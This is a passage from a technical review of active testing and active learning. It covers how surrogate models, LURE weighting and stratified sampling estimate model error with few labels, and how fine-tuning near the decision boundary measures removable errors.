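*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes an alternative that has no weights. The surrogate supplies an expected loss for every input in the pool, and the estimate is the average, as in ProEval:

R̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y π(y|xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), y).

The inputs don't have to be chosen at random, because the tester uses new labels only to improve the surrogate. The proposed selection score favours inputs where the surrogate has high epistemic uncertainty and the possible loss is large.

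Any error in the surrogate passes directly into the estimate. Suppose a surrogate is right about the uncertain group but predicts an error rate of 0.5% for the confident group instead of 2%. The estimate is then 8.4%, and repeated tests may all give nearly the same figure, so the tester can't detect the mistake from the results. On data about metabolic pathways, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that this kind of estimator, with a linear model as the surrogate, had nearly 80 times the squared error of uniform sampling after 500 labels. With a random forest as the surrogate, the estimator beat uniform sampling on the same data.

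Their own method uses predicted labels without relying on them to be correct. A second model guesses the label of every input, which gives a guessed loss ℓ̃ᵢ for each and an average guessed loss R̃ over the pool. LURE then uses

ℓᵢ − λ(ℓ̃ᵢ − R̃)

in place of ℓᵢ, where λ controls the size of the correction. If the sample happens to contain too many inputs with high guessed losses, the correction lowers the estimate. Over the whole pool the corrections add up to zero, so for a fixed λ the estimate is unbiased however poor the guesses are. Poor guesses can still increase its variance. With the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would cut it by 64%.

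On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the corrected estimator had a median squared error of 0.0001 to 0.0002 with 500 labels, compared with 0.0013 for uniform sampling and 0.0025 for plain LURE. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest that plain LURE did worse than uniform sampling because its surrogate predicted the losses poorly, which gave some inputs unsuitable weights.

### Language models that classify text

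Active testing can take a lot of computation because the usual procedure retrains the surrogate as labels arrive and runs the target on the whole pool before choosing which examples to label. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation by using a language model as the surrogate, putting up to 50 labelled examples in its prompt, and never updating it. They also tested surrogates much smaller than the target.

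In the main experiment, the targets were Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, with or without examples in their prompts. They classified film reviews, financial news, subjective and objective sentences, and forum posts that might contain hate speech. Each answer was a single token, scored by log loss. With either Llama 2 model as a fixed surrogate, LURE reduced the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling, across datasets, targets, surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels.

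A small surrogate was often enough. When the 70-billion-parameter model classified financial news with examples in its prompt, using the 7-billion-parameter surrogate to choose which 100 inputs to label reduced squared error by 38% compared with uniform sampling, and using the larger surrogate reduced it by 51%. Berrada and colleagues also replaced the target's predictions in the selection score with the surrogate's predictions, which amounts to choosing inputs by the surrogate's entropy. This still worked well and meant the target had to run only on the selected inputs.

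#### Wrong labels

The method failed badly in one case. On film reviews, with the larger model as both surrogate and target, LURE's squared error after 400 labels was more than three times that of uniform sampling, because some reviews were mislabelled. The target gave the recorded label a probability below about 0.7% for 45 reviews, and 75% of those labels were wrong. The problem disappeared when Berrada and colleagues removed all 136 reviews whose labels had a probability below about 5%.

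A few wrong labels can greatly distort the LURE estimate because LURE gives large weights to reviews that were unlikely to be sampled. If both models confidently predict the correct answer for a mislabelled review, its expected loss is low, so it is unlikely to enter the sample. If it does, the wrong label produces a very large loss, which LURE multiplies by a large weight. The smaller surrogate avoided this problem, probably because its predictions were less accurate and so did not give these reviews such low sampling probabilities.

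A tester can't remove mislabelled inputs before collecting their labels, but can check the label of any sampled input that has both a high loss and a large weight. However, checking and correcting only the labels that count against the model would bias the estimate in its favour.

#### Weak surrogates

Surrogates also did worse on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate answered only 42% correctly. When it chose questions for the larger model with examples in its prompt, the squared error was 23% higher than with uniform sampling after 100 labels and 30% higher after 400. A random sample would have given a tester a better estimate, although Berrada and colleagues describe such failures as graceful. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from a different family, was a better surrogate. Its error was 17% lower than with uniform sampling after 100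 labels and about the same after 400.

#### Estimating the error from one run

A tester runs active testing once and cannot compare the result with the true loss, so Berrada and colleagues estimate the result's precision by bootstrapping. They repeatedly resample the weighted losses, average each resample, and use the variance of these averages to estimate LURE's squared error.

The nominal 95% intervals around that estimate contained the true squared error 88% of the time. For most runs, coverage was about 94% once there were at least 100 labels. These intervals are for the precision of the loss estimate, not for the model's loss. The bootstrap also treats the weighted losses as independent, even though each choice depends on earlier ones.

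Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derive intervals for the loss itself, whose coverage approaches the stated level as the number of labels grows. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, plain LURE's nominal 90% intervals contained the true loss in only 68% of trials. The correction from guessed labels raised coverage to 89–90%.

### Answers of many tokens

Most language models write answers longer than one token. Liu and colleagues adapted LURE to such answers in two ways, one using token entropy averaged over the answer and the other using semantic entropy. Neither beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. Because semantic entropy failed even though it avoids token entropy's sensitivity to wording, Liu and colleagues blame LURE's weights. If the surrogate is certain about a question that the target gets wrong, LURE is unlikely to select the question, and gives its error a large weight if it does.

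In the invented pool, sampling in proportion to the surrogate's entropy has 59% of the variance of uniform sampling if that entropy matches the true error rates. If instead the surrogate gives all 800 confident inputs an entropy of zero, the tester can raise their selection probabilities to a tenth of the uniform level, the minimum that Berrada and colleagues used. Each of the 16 confident errors then has a weight of about ten, and the variance is nearly double that of uniform sampling. Such zeros are common with semantic entropy, which is exactly zero whenever all the sampled answers agree.

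#### A stratified alternative

Liu and colleagues replace individual weights with groups, as in the 47–53 split:

1. A smaller surrogate model answers every question ten times. The tester computes the semantic entropy of the ten answers and their self-consistency, the share that give the most common answer.
2. Questions with zero semantic entropy form one group. The tester ranks the rest by semantic entropy and divides them into four groups of equal size.
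3. Group h, with Nₕ questions and an average self-consistency of pₕ, receives a number of labels proportional to Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75).
4. The tester labels a random sample from each group and weights the group averages by size: R̂ = (1/N) Σₕ Nₕ ℓ̄ₕ, where ℓ̄ₕ is the average loss in group h's sample.

The square root in step 3 replaces the unknown σₕ in Neyman allocation, using the surrogate's self-consistency instead of the target's accuracy. The constant 0.75 limits the harm if self-consistency and accuracy differ. Because the square root is between 0 and 0.5, the sampling rate in one group is at most 1.67 times that in another, apart from rounding. Selection within each group is random, so the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, provided that each group receives at least one label.

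This caution makes the estimate somewhat less precise when the surrogate is accurate. If self-consistency were 60% in the uncertain group of the invented pool and 98% in the confident group, the formula would assign 26 labels to the uncertain group and 74 to the confident group. The variance would be 62% of the variance under uniform sampling, compared with 51% under true Neyman allocation.

#### Gains

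With 70 labels, the method reduced squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. The table shows how many labels each approach needed to reach the same squared error.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Uniform sampling | Stratified method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
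| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is a modest 22.9%, but the method avoids the risk of the large weights that made LURE unreliable. It also does not need access to the target's internal probabilities, so it works with models available only through an online service.

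In a separate comparison on MMLU-Redux, both grouping the questions and choosing how many to label in each group contributed to the gain. Sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the squared error to 91.4% of that of uniform sampling. Allocating labels by self-consistency reduced it further, to 83.7%. Allocating them by the target's true standard deviations, which a tester would not know, averaged 82.8%. At 100 labels, self-consistency appeared to do better than the true standard deviations (80.7% versus 85.7%), so differences of a few points at a single budget are probably noise.

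Liu and colleagues chose the number of groups and the constant 0.75 by comparing errors on MMLU-Redux using all of its labels. A tester with a new task could not repeat that tuning, although nearby values of the constant gave similar results.

### Using internal activations or rewritten questions

*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) groups inputs by the target's internal activations instead of a surrogate's answers. It records the activations in a middle layer just before the target starts to answer, then clusters inputs with similar activations. It labels more inputs from clusters that are large, have had varied results so far or have had few inputs labelled. Within a cluster, it picks the input that brings the distribution of confidence scores in the sample closest to that of the whole cluster.

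AcTracer had the lowest error in 26 of 32 combinations of model and task. The tasks included trivia, mathematics and writing code. The main comparison covered five other selection methods but not uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues object that AcTracer needs activations that online services don't provide, and that its estimate isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. AcTracer doesn't choose inputs randomly within a cluster, so there are no known selection probabilities with which to correct the estimate.

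*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi et al., 2026) keeps LURE but changes the questions. The options in a multiple-choice test differ from one question to the next, which makes uncertainty scores hard to compare. The method turns the model's second most likely option into a statement and asks the model whether it is true or false. The model's probabilities for "true" and "false" then determine the question's chance of being sampled.

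On three sets of medical and science questions, sampling by plain entropy had an average error almost twice that of uniform sampling. The best rule reduced the error by about 40%. It scores each statement by

−½ log p(true) − ½ log p(false).

Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues say this gives less weight to overconfident predictions, but the formula as written gives them more. A prediction split evenly between two classes scores 0.69 nats, while one split 99–1 scores 2.31. If the method uses the formula as written, it may work because it samples confident predictions that plain entropy neglects. The results are averages over only ten runs, and the winning rule was one of nine alternatives to uniform sampling, so the 40% may partly reflect luck.

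The same study shows that grouping does not help if it produces extreme weights. One variant picked a cluster at random and sampled within it by entropy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, LURE's error with this variant was 57% higher than with uniform sampling. A simple average of the same labels was biased, but its error was about half that of uniform sampling.

### Open-ended answers and rare failures

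Liu and colleagues tested only questions whose answers a program can extract and compare with a reference. *Generative Active Testing* is limited to multiple-choice questions, and the target models in Berrada and colleagues' experiments chose from a fixed list of labels. None of the three studies tested essays, advice or long conversations, on which graders may disagree. Inconsistent grading adds noise that better selection of inputs cannot remove. Consistent grading mistakes are worse because they bias the estimate, as wrong labels would, however carefully the tester chooses the sample.

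Rare failures take many labels to measure, even with reliable grading. If a model fails on one input in 1,000, uniform sampling needs about 4,000 labels to estimate that rate with a standard deviation of half its value. A 22.9% reduction would leave about 3,100. A surrogate could reduce the number much further only if it placed most of the failures in a small group, and the tester would still have to sample the rest of the pool to check whether it had.

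## Training experiments that label inputs near the boundary

Developers can also train the model on labelled uncertain inputs. If this improves the model more than training on the same number of random inputs, the model was probably making mistakes on the uncertain inputs that it could learn to correct. In theory, this kind of active learning can require far fewer labels under restrictive conditions. Training experiments measure how much of this reduction remains with real data.

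Recent results on language models are mixed. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty-based rules were among the best ways to choose training texts for small classifiers built on language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty to choose training data for the language models themselves and found no consistent gain over random choice.

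### The loop and its selection rules

Most experiments follow the loop that Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, used for uncertainty sampling:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Apply it to every example in a large unlabelled pool.
3. Select the b examples about which it is least certain.
4. Have a person label them and add them to the training set.
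5. Retrain the classifier and return to step 2 until the labelling budget runs out.

Lewis and Gale compare uncertainty sampling to training on examples that a classifier gets wrong. Nobody knows which examples those are before labelling, so the method uses the classifier's uncertainty to guess. It therefore depends on the same link between uncertainty and error that a tester relies on when searching for mistakes.

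Step 3 can use other selection rules:

- **Least confidence** and **smallest margin** select the inputs with the lowest confidence or the lowest margin.
- **Committee disagreement** trains several models, for example on random resamples of the labelled data, and selects the inputs on which their predictions differ most.
- **BALD** selects the inputs with the highest mutual information, often calculated from dropout passes.

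Retraining a large network after every label is slow, so most experiments select a batch of inputs at a time. Hino warns that the highest-scoring inputs may be nearly identical, so that labelling a second one adds little. Batch selection rules therefore favour diverse inputs. Core-set selection does not use uncertainty and spreads the labels so that every input in the pool is close to a labelled one. BADGE combines diversity with uncertainty by estimating how training on each input would change the model, then selecting inputs with large and dissimilar effects.

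### Comparing a rule with random selection

To test a rule for choosing which inputs to label, researchers usually take a labelled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal only those of the inputs the rule selects. As a control, they select inputs at random, using the same starting examples, number of labels and training procedure. They repeat both methods with several random seeds and measure accuracy on a held-out test set.

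The table shows accuracy in one such comparison, from *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), after each quarter of the selection rounds.

| Rule | One quarter | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.9% | 58.2% | 60.4% | 61.9% |
| Least confidence | 54.5% | 59.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Smallest margin | 54.8% | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| BALD | 54.4% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 62.8% |
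| Core-set | 54.9% | 59.8% | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| BADGE | 55.8% | 60.5% | 63.1% | 64.6% |

Every rule beat random selection. Smallest margin took about three quarters of the rounds to nearly match random selection's final accuracy. However, core-set selection, which does not use uncertainty, did slightly better than smallest margin, so an input can be useful for reasons other than being near the boundary.

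Gains of one to three points are hard to distinguish from the effects of differences in setup. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a finding that the reported performance of random selection varies by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. Researchers therefore need to run the random control themselves, several times, instead of taking its accuracy from an earlier paper. The review also lists very few starting labels, large batches and distribution shift as conditions under which active learning may do no better than random selection.

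Past comparisons also contradict each other. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, describe one study in which random selection beat most selection rules in 89% of experiments, and others in which uncertainty-based rules did best. They suspect that the results conflict because of the many choices made in setting up each experiment. To test this, they ran about 4.6 million combinations of dataset, starting set, classifier, batch size and selection rule, and found that even the software implementation of a rule had a surprising influence.

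### Early results on rare categories and numerical predictions

Lewis and Gale trained classifiers to recognise ten news categories from headlines, using a pool of 319,463 headlines and a separate test set of 51,991. Each category covered between 0.07% and 0.49% of the pool. Each run started with three examples of the category. They then labelled four headlines per round for 249 rounds, two with an estimated probability just above 0.5 and two just below. They used ten different starting sets for each category.

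Random selection needed up to 500 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling to reach the same performance. Much of this difference is probably because the categories were rare, and a random sample can easily miss rare cases. Uncertainty sampling skips most of the obviously irrelevant headlines, but this helps much less when the classes are equally common.

Cohn and colleagues used a different rule for models that predict numbers. For each candidate input, they estimated the likely label and calculated how much training on that labelled input would reduce the variance of the model's predictions, averaged over a set of reference inputs. They then requested a label for the input with the largest expected reduction. Under this rule, an input with high variance can still be a poor choice if labelling it would do little to reduce the variance at other inputs.

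For a neural network, this calculation required inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, and retraining the network after each new example. Cohn and colleagues therefore focused on two simpler kinds of model, for which the rule sharply reduced the number of training examples needed.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

#### Classifiers on fixed representations

Rauch and colleagues used five leading language models and two much smaller baseline models to turn texts into lists of numbers. They trained only a simple linear classifier on these lists, so new labels could move the decision boundary but not change how the language model represented a text. They tested ten classification tasks with 20 rounds of selection and five random seeds.

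In head-to-head comparisons, BADGE, entropy and smallest margin won 62% to 74% of the time on average. Core-set selection won only 15% of the time, although it came second in the table above. Smallest margin was the best strategy in 76% to 94% of cases on three simpler tasks, including sorting news by topic, but rarely on harder ones such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. A win by a tenth of a point counts the same as a win by five, so win rates do not show how many labels a developer would save.

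Diverse texts helped most at the beginning, when a classifier's uncertainty is least reliable. Choosing up to about 300 starting texts from different clusters gave better classifiers than choosing them randomly. This advantage mostly disappeared after five to ten rounds of selection.

#### Training the language model itself

In Oh and colleagues' experiments on online preference training, a language model wrote several answers to each prompt, other AI models judged which answer in a pair was better, and DPO updated the language model. The active method selected the prompts with the highest entropy, and then the pairs in which the language model already most strongly preferred one answer. The control chose pairs at random.

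Oh and colleagues found that the active method had no significant advantage over random selection on Qwen3-1.7B with any of the judges shown. Random selection also remained competitive when they trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5 models as judges. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long with the active method. They suggest that a model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to be a good training set.

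The active method did help when training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained to avoid harmful answers, random selection lowered its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With the active method, the corresponding changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. Some runs with random selection collapsed, which made its results vary widely between seeds. The active method's benefit therefore came from preventing bad runs rather than from learning faster.

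This experiment is only a partial test of labelling near the boundary, because its second stage favours pairs that the model finds easy to separate, which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. The entropy formula also adds up uncertainty over the answer without dividing by its length, so it may favour prompts with long answers. Oh and colleagues did not test any other active learning method or any model with more than 7 billion parameters.

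Despite such results, uncertainty sampling was still the preferred approach among the language researchers surveyed in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025). The survey also warns that a setup chosen in advance may do worse than random selection.

### Measuring distance to a deep network's boundary

An image can be closer to the decision boundary than the network's confidence suggests. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) therefore selects images by distance to the boundary instead of by confidence. It estimates this distance with DeepFool because the exact distance is too hard to compute. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat near the image and moves the image towards it until the predicted class changes. A person labels the images that need the smallest change, and both the original and the altered copy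 of each are added to the training set with the same label.

Ducoffe and Precioso tested their method on handwritten digits, simple drawings, and photographs of shoes and bags, with two network designs and five trials. It always beat random selection, while entropy and BALD sometimes did not. They suggest that the images scoring highest on entropy or BALD may have been too similar to one another. However, their method used two training images for every label, the chosen image and an altered copy, so some of its advantage may come from the copies rather than from the choice of images.

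To find inputs near the boundary, contrastive active learning, which Margatina and colleagues proposed for text, selects inputs that the network represents similarly to labelled examples but for which it predicts very different probabilities. For example, if a network represents two film reviews similarly but classifies one as clearly positive and the other with uncertainty, the boundary probably runs near them.

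### Outliers that a model cannot learn

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. This remained true when the initial labelled set was larger, up to half the pool of examples.

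To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the full dataset and recorded how much probability it gave to each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples, the probability stayed low throughout. They call these examples collective outliers because they form groups with a shared difficulty. Some questions required reading text in the picture, such as a word on a car, and others required outside knowledge. Some were too vague to have a single answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

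The active methods selected many of these examples early. Labelling them did not teach the model to answer similar questions, so it remained uncertain and the methods kept selecting similar ones. BALD should in principle avoid questions that are merely ambiguous, but the dropout versions of the network also gave conflicting predictions on many of the outliers. Core-set selection chose them too, because they differed from the examples already labelled.

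Karamcheti and colleagues found support for this explanation by removing the examples that were hardest to learn. After they removed half the pool, active methods were two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. A developer could not copy this procedure, because identifying these examples required labels for the whole pool.

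One proposed remedy is to train a second classifier on the labels collected so far to recognise unlearnable inputs, and to update it after every round. Another is Patron, which *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs* (2026) uses as a comparison method. Patron links texts with similar meanings and spreads uncertainty scores along the links, which lowers the score of an isolated outlier. It may help less with collective outliers, because their neighbours are also uncertain.

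These results are more encouraging for a tester than for a developer trying to save labels. The uncertainty scores led to whole groups of questions that the models could not answer. Labels on those questions are wasted if the goal is to train efficiently, but a tester could use them to report that the system cannot read text in pictures.

### Training data tied to one model

Labelled data often remains in use after developers replace the model that selected it. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether such data also helps other models. They used three kinds of text classifier, four datasets and three selection rules, and ran each experiment ten times.

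Active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of comparisons when the same kind of model selected the data and trained on it, but in only 37.5% when one kind of model selected the data and another trained on it. If the selection method made no difference, active learning would win about half of the comparisons.

Accuracy could fall substantially when one type of model selected the training data for another. On customer reviews, a convolutional network reached 74.1% accuracy with random data, but only 65.2% with data chosen because a committee of another type of network disagreed about it. Some selection rules also did worse than random selection when the same type of model was used for selection and training. On a set of questions sorted by subject, a convolutional network reached 62.8% accuracy with data selected by a committee of convolutional networks, compared with 70.9% with random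 data. BALD beat random selection on the same task.

Inputs near one model's boundary are a skewed sample of the data. In the made-up example, labels for inputs near 6 help train the classifier whose output changes there. If the same labels were used to train a second classifier whose output changes at 3, many would be for inputs it already classifies correctly and few would be for inputs near its own boundary.

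Active learning was more reliable for finding names of people, places and organisations in text, where it usually beat random selection even after a change of model. Ducoffe and Precioso also report that images selected by their method gave better results than random images when used to train a different network. Examples chosen with one model can therefore help train another, but Lowell and colleagues found no reliable way to predict when they will. Checking whether they do would require labelling a large random sample, which is the work active learning was meant to save. A developer who expects to replace the model can reduce the risk by using part of the labelling budget for random examples.

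### Selecting data for stated targets

In transductive active learning, the developer names a set of target inputs, and the algorithm selects training examples from a separate pool to reduce uncertainty about those targets. Ordinary uncertainty sampling cannot focus on the inputs a developer cares about in this way. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) studies two selection rules. One chooses the example whose label would give the most information about the targets, and the other chooses the example that would most reduce the targets' total variance. The second rule extends the approach of Cohn and colleagues by using chosen targets in place of reference inputs drawn from the whole distribution.

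Suppose a Gaussian process models the values at one target input and two candidate inputs. A noiseless label on a candidate reduces the target's variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between their values. The first candidate has variance 4 and correlation 0.1 with the target, and the second has variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Uncertainty sampling chooses the first, which reduces the target's variance by 1%, whereas the transductive rules choose the second, which reduces it by 81%.

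Under certain assumptions about the model, Hübotter and colleagues prove that after n labels the variance at a target x is at most

η²(x) + Cγₙ/√n.

The first term, η²(x), is the variance that would remain even if the developer knew the true value at every input in the pool. In the second term, C is a constant and γₙ is the most information that n labels from the pool can give about the targets. For many common kernels, the second term shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the pool contains nothing related to a target, η²(x) stays high however many labels the developer collects, as in Young's example with two unrelated kinds of input.

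Hübotter and colleagues apply the rules to a neural network by calculating correlations from the similarity of its internal representations. They took an image network pre-trained on a large photograph collection and fine-tuned it to recognise ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. They also trained a small network to recognise three of the ten handwritten digits. The pools from which examples were selected contained all the classes. Over ten seeds, both rules clearly beat random selection and the other methods tested. The information rule also found examples of the target classes more than twice as often as a search for the images most similar to the targets.

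Random selection was a weak control because only about one in ten random CIFAR-100 images belonged to a target class. Much of the gain may therefore come from finding relevant images rather than the most informative ones among them. In the setting that Hübotter and colleagues describe, the pool images already had labels, so the method reduced the number of training examples needed, but not the labelling work. They tested fine-tuning only on image classification, so it is uncertain how well the same rules would work for language models.

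### What training results reveal about failures

If labelling inputs from one region improves a model more than labelling random inputs, this is indirect evidence that the model had errors in that region that training could remove. The evidence is indirect because experiments usually report accuracy over the whole test set, which does not show where the model improved. The gain may also have another cause, such as more examples of a rare class in Lewis and Gale's experiment or fewer collapsed training runs in Oh and colleagues' experiment. Measuring error inside the region before and after training would be a more direct test.

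A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. The region may contain few mistakes, or its inputs may be ambiguous in ways that cause mistakes no training could fix. The model may also be unable to learn the task, as with questions about text in pictures, or the training batch may have contained too many similar examples.

Labelling uncertain inputs can also fail to help because the uncertainty scores are poor. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) tested models that predict the formation energy of materials. The test compounds contained fluorine and were very different from the training data. None of the uncertainty estimates beat random selection over five seeds, even after calibration. The models may still have made many correctable mistakes on these compounds, because the experiment tested only whether the scores helped choose which ones to label.

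A real improvement may also be too small to notice in overall accuracy. Suppose a failure region contains 1% of the test inputs and the model is wrong on half of them. Correcting all these mistakes would raise accuracy by only half a percentage point, which differences between random seeds could easily hide.

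## Fine-tuning near the estimated boundary as a way to measure failures

A tester could also study the original model by labelling inputs from a region where it is unsure, fine-tuning a copy on some of them, and comparing the two models' errors in that region. The result might support three different claims: that the copy better estimates where the correct answer changes, that training could have removed some of the original's errors, or that the copy reveals how the original behaves.

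### What a tuned copy can show

The made-up classifier from earlier sections switches its answer at 6, although the correct answer changes at 5. Suppose its uncertainty is high for inputs between 4.5 and 7.5. A tester fine-tunes a copy on labelled inputs from this range, and the copy then switches at 4.9.

The copy gives a better estimate of the true boundary, with an error of 0.1 instead of 1. It adds no information about the original's decision boundary, which the tester already knew was at 6.

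The copy also shows that the original's errors could be removed. If inputs are spread evenly over the band, the original is wrong on a third of them and the copy on about 3%. Both models use the same information, so ambiguous inputs cannot explain the errors that the copy avoids.

The copy does not always behave like the original. It is wrong between 4.9 and 5, where the original is right. A tester who searched the copy for mistakes would report a failure that the original doesn't have and miss the original's much larger failure between 5 and 6. Training may also have changed the copy's answers between 8.5 and 9, far from any training example.

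Models with similar accuracy can differ in how easily their answers change. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) kept a network's internal representations fixed and retrained only the last layer, which turns those representations into answers. Accuracy barely changed, but the decision boundary moved, which affected whether a small shift in an input's representation would change the answer. The differences between networks were larger. Two digit classifiers differed in accuracy by about one percentage point, yet a search with a fixed budget changed the answer 65 percentage points more often for one than for the other.

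### The drop in error as a lower bound

The measurement has four steps:

1. Use the original model to define a band near its boundary, for example all inputs with a margin below 0.2. Label a random sample from the band.
2. Split the sample into a tuning half and a test half.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the tuning half.
4. Run both models on the test half and compare their error rates.

The band has to stay fixed after the first step, because if the tester redrew it using the copy's uncertainty, the two error rates would be measured on different inputs.

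Let R(f) be the original's true error rate in the band, R(g) the copy's, and R* the lowest rate that any model could achieve there. No model beats the lowest possible error, so R(g) ≥ R*, and therefore

R(f) − R(g) ≤ R(f) − R*.

The right-hand side is the original's excess error in the band. The true drop in error is a lower bound on it.

In an invented example, the test half contains 500 inputs, and the original model is wrong on 30% of them. A copy fine-tuned on 500 targeted examples from the band is wrong on 18% of the same inputs, and a second copy fine-tuned on 500 random examples from the whole pool is wrong on 26%. Ignoring sampling noise, fine-tuning can remove at least 12 percentage points of the original model's error. Targeting accounts for 8 of those points, because random examples removed only 4.

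The lower bound does not depend on the random control, because any errors the copy removed were removable, even if it improved only through longer training. The control tests whether labels from the band helped more than labels from elsewhere.

The argument does not require fine-tuning, because the inequality holds for any model that receives the same input. If an existing larger model is wrong on 15% of the test half, the original's excess error is at least 15 points. Fine-tuning adds evidence that this particular model can learn to avoid the errors.

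The bound applies only to inputs in the band. If the band contains 10% of all inputs, a 12-point drop there means at least 1.2 points of excess error overall. Confident errors outside the band could add much more.

#### Using disagreements to find the original's errors

Comparing the models input by input gives more detail than comparing their error rates. The 500 invented test inputs might divide like this:

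| | Targeted copy right | Targeted copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 325 | 25 |
| Original wrong | 85 | 65 |

Training corrected 85 errors and introduced 25, for a net reduction of 60, or 12 points. Where labels are partly random, a model that changes its answers will by chance be right on some inputs and wrong on others, so the 85 corrections are not a lower bound on the number of removable errors.

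The original model and the copy disagree on 110 inputs, and the original is wrong on 77% of those, compared with 30% of the whole test half. A tester could run both models on unlabelled inputs from the band and check the disagreements first. This uses the copy as a surrogate model, but every reported failure still comes from running the original. This method would miss errors that the models share, such as the 65 here.

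### The errors that remain

The copy's remaining 18% error may come from noisy labels or from a pattern the copy failed to learn. If the labels in the band are so noisy that even the best model would be wrong on 18% of inputs, the original's excess error is exactly 12 points. If the correct answers are all clear, the excess is 30 points. The test results are the same in both cases.

Labelling some inputs twice can help distinguish them. Suppose there are two classes, and two people label each input independently and disagree only because the input is ambiguous. If the less likely label has probability m, they disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), which is between m and 2m. The lowest possible error rate is therefore between half the disagreement rate and the full rate. If people disagree on 12% of the band, the lowest possible error is between 6% and 12%, and the original model's excess error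 is between 18 and 24 percentage points. Shared mistakes or a careless labeller would distort this estimate.

Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, also separate an irreducible part from a reducible one, but for a different quantity: the final score of a training run. They divide the expected squared error of the best possible forecast of that score into

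E[Var(S | I∞)] + E[Var(S | I_c) − Var(S | I∞)],

where S is the final score, I_c is the information available after an amount of computation c, and I∞ is the information from the complete run. Watching more of the run cannot reduce the first part. The second part, which they call optimisation variance, shrinks as c grows. Under their assumptions it eventually shrinks no faster than K/c^α, where K and α depend on the task and the training method. With α = 0.5, for example, halving this variance takes at least about four times the computation.

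The irreducible part here is not label noise. A run could have a completely predictable score of 82% whether 18% of the labels are random or all of them are correct. The decomposition can help a developer decide how long to watch a trial run before stopping it, but not whether the remaining errors are worth fixing.

Bad luck in training can also cause a small drop. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, ran 36 combinations of model and training-set size 59 times each. When they trained RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples to detect false answers, most runs reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several were close to chance. A tester who trained one copy this way could easily get a failed run and conclude that the original had no removable errors.

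If each run has an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance that three runs all fail is 0.8%. The tester may keep the best copy, because the lower bound holds for any model, but has to choose it using inputs outside the test half, since choosing the copy that scores best on the test half would exaggerate the drop. To compare targeted with random examples, the tester should include every run of both kinds, because picking the best ones could hide a difference in how often they fail.

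### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The nearest established method starts with a set of difficult examples instead of a band of uncertain ones. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took challenge datasets, which other researchers had built to make models fail, and fine-tuned models on a small part of each. They then tested the models on the rest of the challenge set and on the original test set. They distinguish three outcomes:

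- The model now does well on both test sets. Its original training data probably lacked this kind of example.
- Neither score changes. The model may be unable to learn what the challenge requires.
- The score on the original test set falls. The two datasets may follow conflicting patterns.

Most of the challenge sets tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another. One set added the irrelevant phrase "and true is true" to the second sentence. Training a model called ESIM on 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, closed over 90% of the performance gap, and its score on the original test stayed high. For spelling errors, more training examples barely helped, even with a version of ESIM that could read individual characters.

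The first outcome is clear evidence that the error can be removed. The second is weaker evidence, because a better model or more examples might have succeeded. Liu, Schwartz and Smith also warn that if nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, the model may just learn to always give that label.

Their method could serve as a template for boundary-targeted tuning, with the band replacing the challenge set. Its second test, on ordinary data, is a useful check that the four-step measurement lacks.

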